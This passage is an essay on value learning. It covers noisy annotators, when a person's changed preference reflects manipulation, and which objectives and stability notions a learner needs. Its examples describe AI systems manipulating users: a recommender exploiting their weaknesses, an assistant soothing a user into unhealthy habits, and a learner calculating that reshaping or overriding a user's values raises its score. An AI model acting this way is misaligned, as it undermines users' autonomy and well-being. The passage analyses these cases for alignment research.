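Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. In the appendix, which uses repeated votes by five annotators, verdicts changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half could vote and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. If the dataset had about 150 requests, the 18.6% would match these two counts added together, and removing the less consistent annotators would have changed about 11% of verdicts. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would have changed if they had removed a random half.

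The measure of consistency is a bigger problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random groups of requests. Someone who rates some self-harm requests as far worse than others will therefore tend to look less consistent than someone who rates them all the same. The "consistent" annotators also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering might remove both careless annotators and those who distinguish carefully between requests.

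One objection the paper answers is that reward models can already account for noise, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer from someone with no view contains no information about her values, but an answer that depends on the wording contains some, so developers should treat the two differently. They accept that someone who picks an option in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on.

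They respond to the objection that annotators were just inattentive by saying that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. This makes general carelessness less likely, but an attentive person can still misread an item. On cost, they estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting improves the reward model.

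Their scheme has no category for a person who changed her mind between two ratings. That matters a good deal for questions like who should get a kidney, though little for greetings.

### A true article with a hidden purpose

Suppose Nora's switch wasn't noise, and she keeps choosing B under every heading. The learner now needs to know whether Tom manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Tom's article is a difficult case for all three, because it was true and relevant and Nora thought about it.

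If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, Tom didn't manipulate Nora. But guilt trips and exaggeration wouldn't count as manipulation either, so this standard is too high, according to the encyclopedia entry. A weaker version defines manipulation as hidden influence, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe as influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Nora knows that she read an article, but not that Tom picked it to help B.

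Tom's influence therefore counts as hidden only if hiding his intention is enough. The philosopher Radim Belohrad has argued that it is. On that view, Tom manipulated Nora, but he might not have if he had begun by saying that B was his friend. Accounts based on hidden influence also have trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which the target almost always notices.

One could say instead that a manipulator exploits a weakness in how people decide. For example, a surgeon might quote a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, knowing that more patients then agree to the operation. Tom exploited readers' tendency not to ask what an article leaves out. But a teacher who has to fit a subject into one lesson also relies on students not asking about everything she omits. Anyone defending this account would need to explain why Tom exploited his audience and the teacher did not.

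*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential, but rejects it. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that he thinks she shouldn't. Tom tricked Nora if he believes that the convictions ought to count and kept the second article back so that she would neglect them. If he sincerely believes that only the children should count, he didn't trick her, even though she read the same words and switched for the same reason. The account is also hard to apply to a recommendation algorithm that shows her the article because it keeps people on the site, since the algorithm may contain nothing that corresponds to an opinion about what she ought to believe.

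Accounts that define manipulation as pressure cover nagging and guilt trips. On these accounts, Tom would have manipulated Nora if he had sulked until she picked B, but sending her an article put no pressure on her.

The verdict on Tom therefore depends on which account we use, and often on facts about Tom. A learner that examined only Nora's beliefs, reasons and choices couldn't reach a verdict on him.

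The same problem arises for whoever designs Nora's card. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative because every choice has to be framed somehow. In the encyclopedia entry's counterexample, Jones is on a train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people, and he takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The card likewise needs some heading, but that doesn't excuse a designer who chooses "Family and prognosis" to get B the kidney.

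### What would make a revision legitimate

Even if nobody manipulated Nora, a learner shouldn't necessarily follow her new view, because a fever or a false rumor might have caused the change. Several tests are meant to identify good changes.

The simplest test is whether the person changed her mind because of better information. Miriam, who gave up on the flu vaccine when she learned how little it would help, passes easily. But Nora passes too, because Tom's article gave her true and relevant information. The test would have to require a fair sample of the relevant facts, and someone would have to judge what is fair. It also leaves out changes that don't depend on facts, as when a person listens to jazz for months and comes to love it, mainly because she has learned how to listen.

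A learner could instead ask the person afterwards whether she endorses the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this fails. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that users end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries than if it keeps encouraging good habits. It soothes Alice's worries, and she ends up happily eating fast food. She endorses the result, but it would have horrified her at the start.

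Later endorsement is also a poor test for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a patient has waited eight years for a kidney and now says she would rather stay on dialysis. She may have built a good life around it, or she may have stopped hoping because hoping was painful. If the learner takes her off the waiting list, it will make permanent the lack of options that may have produced her preference.

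Nobody needs to have manipulated her, and she may have known all the facts. But a learner shouldn't dismiss every such preference, because coming to terms with what one can't have is often sensible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended many adaptive preferences as rational, and uses the person's own endorsement to pick out the acceptable ones. That may work for someone who can still imagine the alternative clearly, but it works less well if she has adapted so thoroughly that she also endorses the adaptation.

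Requiring people to endorse a change beforehand would have protected Alice, but it would also prevent changes that people are later glad of. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that stuck to his initial views would encourage those patterns. People can also endorse a change that then turns out badly. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life if he became one.

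Another test is whether the person would accept the process that changed her view if she knew everything about it. This works well in Tom's case, because someone can tell Nora about his friendship with B, give her the missing article, and see whether she keeps her new view. But a committed cult member may know exactly how the cult recruited her and admire its methods. And Nora might reject a sound conclusion because she is annoyed at having learned it from Tom.

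Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change came about, not by whether the new values are good. The standard is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who keeps going to concerts because she suspects that jazz is worth the effort meets this standard, but a cult member made to love jazz with drugs and psychological techniques does not. Ammann treats a person who becomes obsessed with jazz through recommended videos as a mixed case.

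Ammann offers this as a starting point, and parenthood shows why it needs more work. People can choose to have a child, but they can't stop halfway, and many don't foresee how much their priorities will change. A learner would serve a parent badly if it ignored her new priorities because she couldn't have reversed them.

### Eight objectives for a system that can change its user

Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should maximize if its actions can change what its user values. They start from a standard model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed reward for each step. In their version, the reward also depends on the person's state of mind, θ:

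reward for a step = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The system's actions can change θ as well as s, so the same step can have a different reward on Friday than on Monday.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The original Bob scores each such step at −100. Once he has seen the theories he becomes a believer and scores each step at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0, and that the system shows him theories three times. The total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

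- If Bob scores each step as it happens, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
- If the original Bob scores all three, it is −300.
- If the final Bob scores all three, it is +300.

A system that maximizes the first or last total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Using the original Bob's scores would prevent this here, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would have kept him one.

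The paper compares eight objectives and finds a weakness in each:

| Whose judgment counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by changing people into ones who are easier to please, such as Bob |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves him satisfied |
| The person at the start | His first views become locked in, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
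| The people he might have become without the system | The system can't help him improve on that course, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how his views develop | The system can't help him change for the better, and often the only safe policy is to do nothing |
| The person at the next step only | Clickbait pleases him now and costs him later, and the system can't plan ahead |
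| One version of the person that the designers consider right | The designers have to choose it, and satisfying that version can still turn him into someone else |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | When the versions disagree strongly, the system can only do nothing |

The last objective permits influence as long as every version of the person agrees that it does no harm. A tutor could pass this test if the student, both before and after the lessons, would be glad to learn algebra. The objective can't resolve Bob's case, because the two versions of Bob disagree about everything the system could do to him.

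Carroll and colleagues also point out that the scores in the conspiracy theory example could be the same in a case where the influence seems desirable. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first but would later hate to lose. So even Nora's exact rankings of the patients before and after her change, together with how she would have ranked them without Tom, wouldn't be enough for a learner to determine whether to follow the change.

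These examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes we know what the person's views would have been if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain "cautiously optimistic" because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

### What a stated reason adds

Reasons provide some of the information that the rankings leave out. If Nora only clicks on B, the learner has no claim to check. If she also says "I read that children who lose a parent do badly at school", the learner can check whether this is true and find out where she read it and what else she read. It can then correct any mistake and see whether she goes back to A.

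People can also say how they do and don't want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't represent such wishes directly. Nora could say in advance that she wants to hear new medical facts but doesn't want anyone to send her stories about individual patients. That wouldn't settle every case, since she might later be grateful for a story, but it would give the learner a standard that Tom had no part in setting.

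But a manipulated person has reasons too. Nora gives the same reason whether Tom sent her the article or she found it herself, and she is sincere both times. The reason may be a good one, because three children do depend on B. The two cases differ in how she came by the reason and what she didn't get to see. She may be able to report some of this, such as who sent the article, but she can't report what Tom withheld.

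Reasons don't reliably rule out noise either. When Johansson and Hall swapped people's choices, the participants gave reasons for options they had never picked, so a new answer with a new reason could still be a slip. Lacking a reason is also weak evidence of noise, because someone who has gradually come to care more about children may not be able to say why.

### Checks to run, in order

The checks below start with noise, because it makes sense to find out whether Nora's mind changed before investigating who changed it. The later checks are more intrusive and could themselves alter her view.

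1. **Check the record.** Show Nora the full card and ask which patient she meant to choose. Don't show her only the recorded answer, since she may defend it even if it is wrong.
2. **Ask again.** Repeat the question on at least two later days without asking for reasons. If she keeps going back and forth, treat the patients as nearly tied. As Heise's method shows, two answers can't separate error from change.
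3. **Vary the presentation.** Use both headings and change the order of the rows. If her answer follows the heading, she hasn't settled on A or B.
4. **Ask what happened.** If the new answer holds, ask what she read, whom she talked to and what now seems more important. Check the factual claims, correct any that are false and let her choose again.
5. **Look at the source.** Find out who supplied the new considerations, what that person wanted and what he left out. Have someone with no stake in the outcome give her the missing material.
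6. **Disclose the process.** Tell her how the change seems to have come about and ask whether she still accepts it. Compare her answer with anything she said beforehand about the kinds of influence she welcomes.
7. **Look for missing options.** If she has stopped wanting something she couldn't have, ask what she would choose if it became available. Where possible, make it available before asking.

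If Nora keeps choosing B after reading both articles and learning about Tom's friendship, the learner has good grounds to follow her, even if Tom did manipulate her on Wednesday, because she now has reasons that don't depend on what he concealed. If she returns to A, the learner shouldn't immediately conclude that A was her real view. In the experiments by Palta and colleagues, an argument against an answer had more effect than one in favor, so the second article might have moved her too far the other way. The learner should wait a few weeks and ask again, because much of the effect of persuasion wears off.

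### Cases the checks can't decide

The checks can't determine whether to trust Bob's current views or his earlier ones. Suppose he became a conspiracy theorist years ago. He answers consistently, knows how his views changed and approves of the change, but his former self would have rejected every step. The learner could correct the conspiracy theories because they are false, but the same conflict can arise over religion or how much to sacrifice for a career, where there may be no error to correct. The learner then has to take a position on which views deserve authority, because more data about Bob won't settle the question.

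They also depend on being able to trace the influence. Tom sent one article on one day. If Nora's view had shifted over two years of recommended videos, all true but none decisive, nobody could gather everything she hadn't seen. There might be no person whose intentions would show whether she had been manipulated, and no earlier time when her views were free of such influence.

The dialysis patient raises a different problem if no kidney will ever become available. The learner can ask what she would choose if one did, but she has to answer as someone who has adapted to life without one, and the learner can't test her answer by offering her a kidney.

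The learner may also be the source of the influence. An assistant that has discussed organ donation with Nora for months would have to judge its own selection of facts in step 5, and in step 6 it would be asking someone it had helped to change. An independent reviewer could read the conversations, which would be easier than reconstructing what Tom left out. But the reviewer would still have to decide what a fair selection would have contained, and could reasonably disagree with both Nora and the assistant.

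## What kind of stability a value learner needs

The checks on Nora's switch assume that a learner should follow some changes in her view and ignore others. If so, the learner needs a target that stays the same when something irrelevant changes and changes when something relevant does. A new heading on the card shouldn't change how a learner ranks the two patients. But if Nora rejects B for his convictions, learns that they belong to another man with the same name, and still rejects B for them, her view is too stable.

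### A slogan that never changes

Imagine that Victor answers every question about who should get a kidney with "Every life is sacred". He says it on Monday and on Friday, under both headings, and in front of people who disagree. His reason has perfect retest stability, frame invariance and resistance to pressure, but a learner can't infer from it whom he would choose, because it applies equally to every patient.

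Ruth always says "Violent offenders go last". Her slogan helps a learner predict her choices, but she repeats it about B even after a court has overturned his convictions. A researcher who measured only stability would rate Victor and Ruth above Nora, who wavers because she sees reasons to favor each patient.

A better test would measure two kinds of change. Suppose Nora's answers change on 10% of pairs when a researcher changes the heading, and on 60% when he changes how many children the patients have. Victor's reason never changes in either case. His result is better than Nora's in the first case but much worse in the second.

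### Four uses, four requirements

How much stability a learner needs, and of which kind, depends on what it does with the target.

| Use | Stability it needs most | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next choice | A regular pattern of choices, including any regular effect of the frame | Frame invariance |
| Deciding a new case | Generality and frame invariance | The same answer years later |
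| Advising someone over years | The same answer from week to week, unless her view has changed | The same answer after ten years |
| Optimising hard | Resistance to pressure, above all from the learner itself | Very little, since hard optimisation magnifies other errors too |

A learner that only predicts can treat framing effects as useful information. A shop that knows people prefer the right-most stockings can use this to forecast its sales without knowing what customers want in stockings.

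Deciding a new case is harder because the person hasn't chosen yet, and the case will reach the learner under some label. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks, but they expect a reward model trained on narrow judgments, such as how well an answer follows instructions, to be a poor guide outside that context.

They discuss how an adviser who stays with someone for years could aim at that person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more. They consider this only a partial solution, because people's values can also change for reasons other than learning new facts.

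### Why hard optimisation is different

A learner optimises hard when it searches a large number of possible actions for the one that scores highest against its target. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a mild version. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five features of a video relate to his preferences and five to his irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. The formula is:

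P(he watches to the end) = e^(−d₁² − d₂²)

Here d₁ is the distance between the video and his preferences, and d₂ is the distance between its tricks and his weaknesses. A video that exploits his weaknesses can therefore work as well as one that suits his preferences. A recommender with information about both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of videos, while one that always picked the video they would like best managed about 46%. But the first left users worse off than if they had done something else (a score of about −2.4, where 0 is the value of their other activities), and the second left them better off (about +3). The exact scores depend on how Gorman and Armstrong set the scale, but a recommender that started with information only about people's preferences served them worse as it learned their weaknesses.

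The users' preferences in this simulation never change. If a learner can change them, it has another way to raise its score. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how this could tempt even a learner that is nearly certain what someone values. Suppose that helping Nora as she is would be worth 10 points. The learner could instead turn her into someone who craves a thing that is very easy to supply. It gives only a 1% chance to the idea that this craving would count as her real values, but satisfying it would then be worth 400 points. If her old values are still the real ones, her new life scores 8 by their standard. The expected score from changing her is:

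0.01 × 400 + 0.99 × 8 = 11.92

That is more than 10, so the learner changes her. If Nora is not fully rational, the learner can gain by taking over her decisions even when it is certain of her values, because it can pursue them better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not account for self-determination.

Freezing Nora's current views would remove a hard optimiser's incentive to change them, but it would also lock in her mistakes. The optimiser therefore needs a target that is difficult for it to influence but still responds to what she learns elsewhere.

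### Keeping the comparisons that survive every frame

One way to stop headings from moving the target is to keep only the comparisons on which every heading agrees. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule of this kind for welfare economics. Option x is unambiguously better than option y if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and whatever the frame:

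x P* y ⇔ she never picks y from any set that contains both, under any frame

Bernheim and Rangel need a way to tell the frame from the options, so they suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the option. The time at which Nora decides and the heading she reads are conditions under which she chooses, so they belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel allow other analysts to separate frame from option differently.

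Suppose patient A would gain the most years from the kidney, B has three children and a long wait, and C is like A but would gain slightly fewer years. Nora chooses as follows:

| Patients on offer | Choice under "Waiting list and prognosis" | Choice under "Family and prognosis" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | C | B |
| A, B and C | A | B |

Nora never picks C when A is available, so A is unambiguously better than C. She picks A over B under one heading and B over A under the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. It doesn't rank B and C either. If all three patients need the kidney, a learner can rule out C but can't choose between A and B.

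The ranking can have gaps, but it can't contain a circle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Nora couldn't pick any of them if offered all three, since each would lose to another. This argument relies on knowing what she would choose from all three, so a learner that only collects comparisons of pairs, as in the usual form of RLHF, could still end up with a circle.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without overruling a choice. If P* doesn't rank x above y, then the person picked y at least once when she could have had x. Any rule that ranks x above y overrules that choice.

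The drawback of this caution is that each frame we add can remove a comparison but never restore one. Mistakes can also remove comparisons. If Nora picks A over C 95% of the time, she has only a 36% chance of picking A twenty times in a row, and a single slip removes the ranking. A learner could instead go by what she usually picks, but Bernheim and Rangel object that there is no obvious way to count frames, and that she may understand her options best in a rare frame.

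They would rather exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitors wanted to be hit. But asking Nora which of her conflicting choices should count doesn't resolve the conflict, because her answer is another choice made under some frame.

### The same filter for reasons

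A learner could apply a similar filter to reasons. The simplest version keeps only the reasons Nora gives under every heading. Suppose she mentions years of life and waiting time under the first heading, and years of life and children under the second. The filter keeps only years of life, so the learner gives the kidney to A. Unlike P*, this filter leads the learner to override one of her choices, because it drops both considerations in B's favor and keeps the one in A's.

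It is safer to show her the combined list under each heading and keep whatever she accepts both times. If she accepts all three considerations, A still beats C, because the two differ only in years of life. The list contains no weights, so it doesn't rank A against B or B against C. In this example, the list gives the same partial ranking as her choices did.

The list of reasons can also rank patients Nora has never seen, which P* can't do. If a fourth patient would gain more years than A, has as many children as B and has waited as long, the list puts that patient above the other three. This works only if each reason counts in the same direction in every case, which particularists deny.

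A range of weights would settle more cases. Ignoring waiting time, suppose Nora gives each extra year of life a weight of 0.1, and each child 0.2 under one heading and 0.5 under the other. If A would gain ten more years than B, those years count for 1.0 in A's favor. B's three children count for 0.6 under the first heading and 1.5 under the second, so A leads by 0.4 under the first and trails by 0.5 under the second. If B had only one child, A would lead under both, by 0.8 and 0.5.

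Victor's slogan would survive either filter, so a learner should also discard any reason that never favors one patient over another.

### People whose choices don't follow the frame

Another approach is to look for people whom the frame doesn't affect. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out when a researcher can infer preferences from those who choose consistently across frames. They illustrate their methods with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans, where the frame is the default.

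Suppose 40% of employees join a plan when they have to opt in, and 90% stay in it when they have to opt out. If no one would go against both defaults, then 40% would be in the plan under either default, 10% would be out of it under either, and 50% would follow the default. Among the half who would choose the same way under both defaults, 80% want the plan. A researcher can estimate these shares without observing anyone twice, as long as defaults are assigned at random.

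All, some or none of the other half could want the plan, so the share of all employees who want it is between 40% and 90%. The 80% figure applies to everyone only if people who follow the default are as likely to want the plan as people who don't. Goldin and Reck therefore say that to infer a whole population's preferences, researchers need to study how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame.

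The two may well be related for values, since the more consistent annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues' data also rated requests as more harmful.

### Why behavior can't separate values from biases

All these methods assume that some choices reflect a person's values and others reflect framing or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't tell the two apart from behavior alone. They divide a person into a reward, which is what she values, and a planner, which turns the reward into choices and contains all her biases. Any reward fits any behavior if we are free to choose the planner, because we can pick one that ignores the reward and produces whatever she does.

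More data wouldn't help, because the proof already supposes that the learner knows what she would do in every situation. One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that three absurd explanations of Nora are about as simple as any can be:

- She values nothing, and just happens to act as she does.
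- She values doing exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks what she hates most.

Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length. If Nora wants to save parents and is fairly good at getting what she wants, someone who wants parents to die and is equally good at getting the opposite of what she wants would make the same choices. It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but the mirror image is a problem even if that conjecture is false.

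Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem by not looking for values behind the choices. But they still can't distinguish frames from options using choices alone.

People infer each other's values all the time, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions that we didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that moral values matter more than tastes when the two conflict.

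### Do stated reasons fill the gap?

Nora can state some of these assumptions herself. She might say that the heading shouldn't influence her, or that her concern for the children matters more than her dislike of drinking. If the learner treats these statements as true, it can rule out the mirror image and classify the heading as part of the frame.

But talking is behavior too, so the proof applies to it. Someone who wanted parents to die and always said the opposite of what she wanted would produce the same sentences. To learn anything from Nora's words, the learner has to assume that they mean what they usually mean, that she is trying to tell the truth, and that she knows herself well enough for her report to be informative. We make the first two assumptions whenever we talk to anyone. The third is riskier, as the experiments with swapped choices showed.

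Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds better cards. We could tell which by seeing her reasoning, but only if we knew that the part that looks like an estimate of her chances really is one.

They also warn against simply accepting people's accounts of their own values, because those accounts can change with the order of questions or the arguments people have heard. A learner that uses stated reasons therefore still has to decide which of Nora's statements to believe. That is more manageable than the hopeless problem it no longer faces, which was to consider that she might secretly want the reverse of everything she pursues.

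### Target, evidence or check

A developer could give stated reasons any of three roles:

| Role of reasons | What the learner does when Nora picks B and cites the children | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Tries to do what helps parents | Reasons come without weights, and a hard optimiser could teach her ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Evidence about the target | Raises its estimate of how much she cares about children | It needs a model of how headings and audiences affect what she says |
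| Check on choices | Follows her choice, but would have asked again if the reason hadn't fitted | It misses errors when she makes up a reason to fit a wrong record |

A learner that treats reasons as evidence can account for the circumstances in which they were given. Suppose people who care most about children cite them 60% of the time, and other people 30%. If Nora cites children, that doubles the odds that she is in the first group. If the card has the family heading, the figures might be 75% and 60%, and the same reason would raise the odds by only a quarter.

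Gorman and Armstrong see a danger in this design. To discount the heading, the learner needs a model of how headings sway Nora, and in their simulation a recommender with that kind of model used it against people. They would rather a system learn values directly than learn biases and infer the values from behavior. A developer could perhaps use the model of her biases only to interpret what she says, and keep it away from the part of the system that decides what to show her.

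Treating reasons as evidence seems best in most of the four uses, because choices and reasons can then correct each other. Using reasons as a check may be enough for a system that does little with what it learns. Making reasons the target suits a system that has to act on grounds people would defend, provided it doesn't optimise strongly. None of the three designs stops a powerful optimiser from changing the person whose choices and reasons it learns from.

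### Governing the change itself

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address that problem directly. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and that these change over time and form partly through interaction with technology. Since an AI system will influence its users anyway, they want developers to govern how it does so. The system should improve people's well-being within five constraints:

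- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't set a person's short-term wants too far against her commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she doesn't look back on the result with much regret.
- **Bounded influence:** it doesn't shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

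Bounded influence comes closest to the stability that hard optimisation requires. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences with the system to their expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, at each point in time. They cap both the distance at any one time and the total over time. Suppose Nora's weight per child would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 over a year without the assistant, and to 0.53 with it. With the assistant, her weight changes by 0.13, but only 0.03 counts as the assistant's influence. The cap leaves her free to change her mind for other reasons.

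The measure treats a fair pair of articles and a one-sided pair the same if they move her equally far, so it needs the other constraints. Because it compares expected preferences, it would show no influence from an assistant that was equally likely to push her weight up or down by 0.3. Choosing the baseline is also a value judgment. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, and they accept that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

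They offer the framework as a sketch and leave the measures and limits to others. They argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so not every system needs to meet all of them. A program that asks Nora about one pair of patients and never speaks to her again might need little beyond a repeated question and a second heading. An assistant that talks to her every day would have to estimate who she would have become without it, which nobody can observe.
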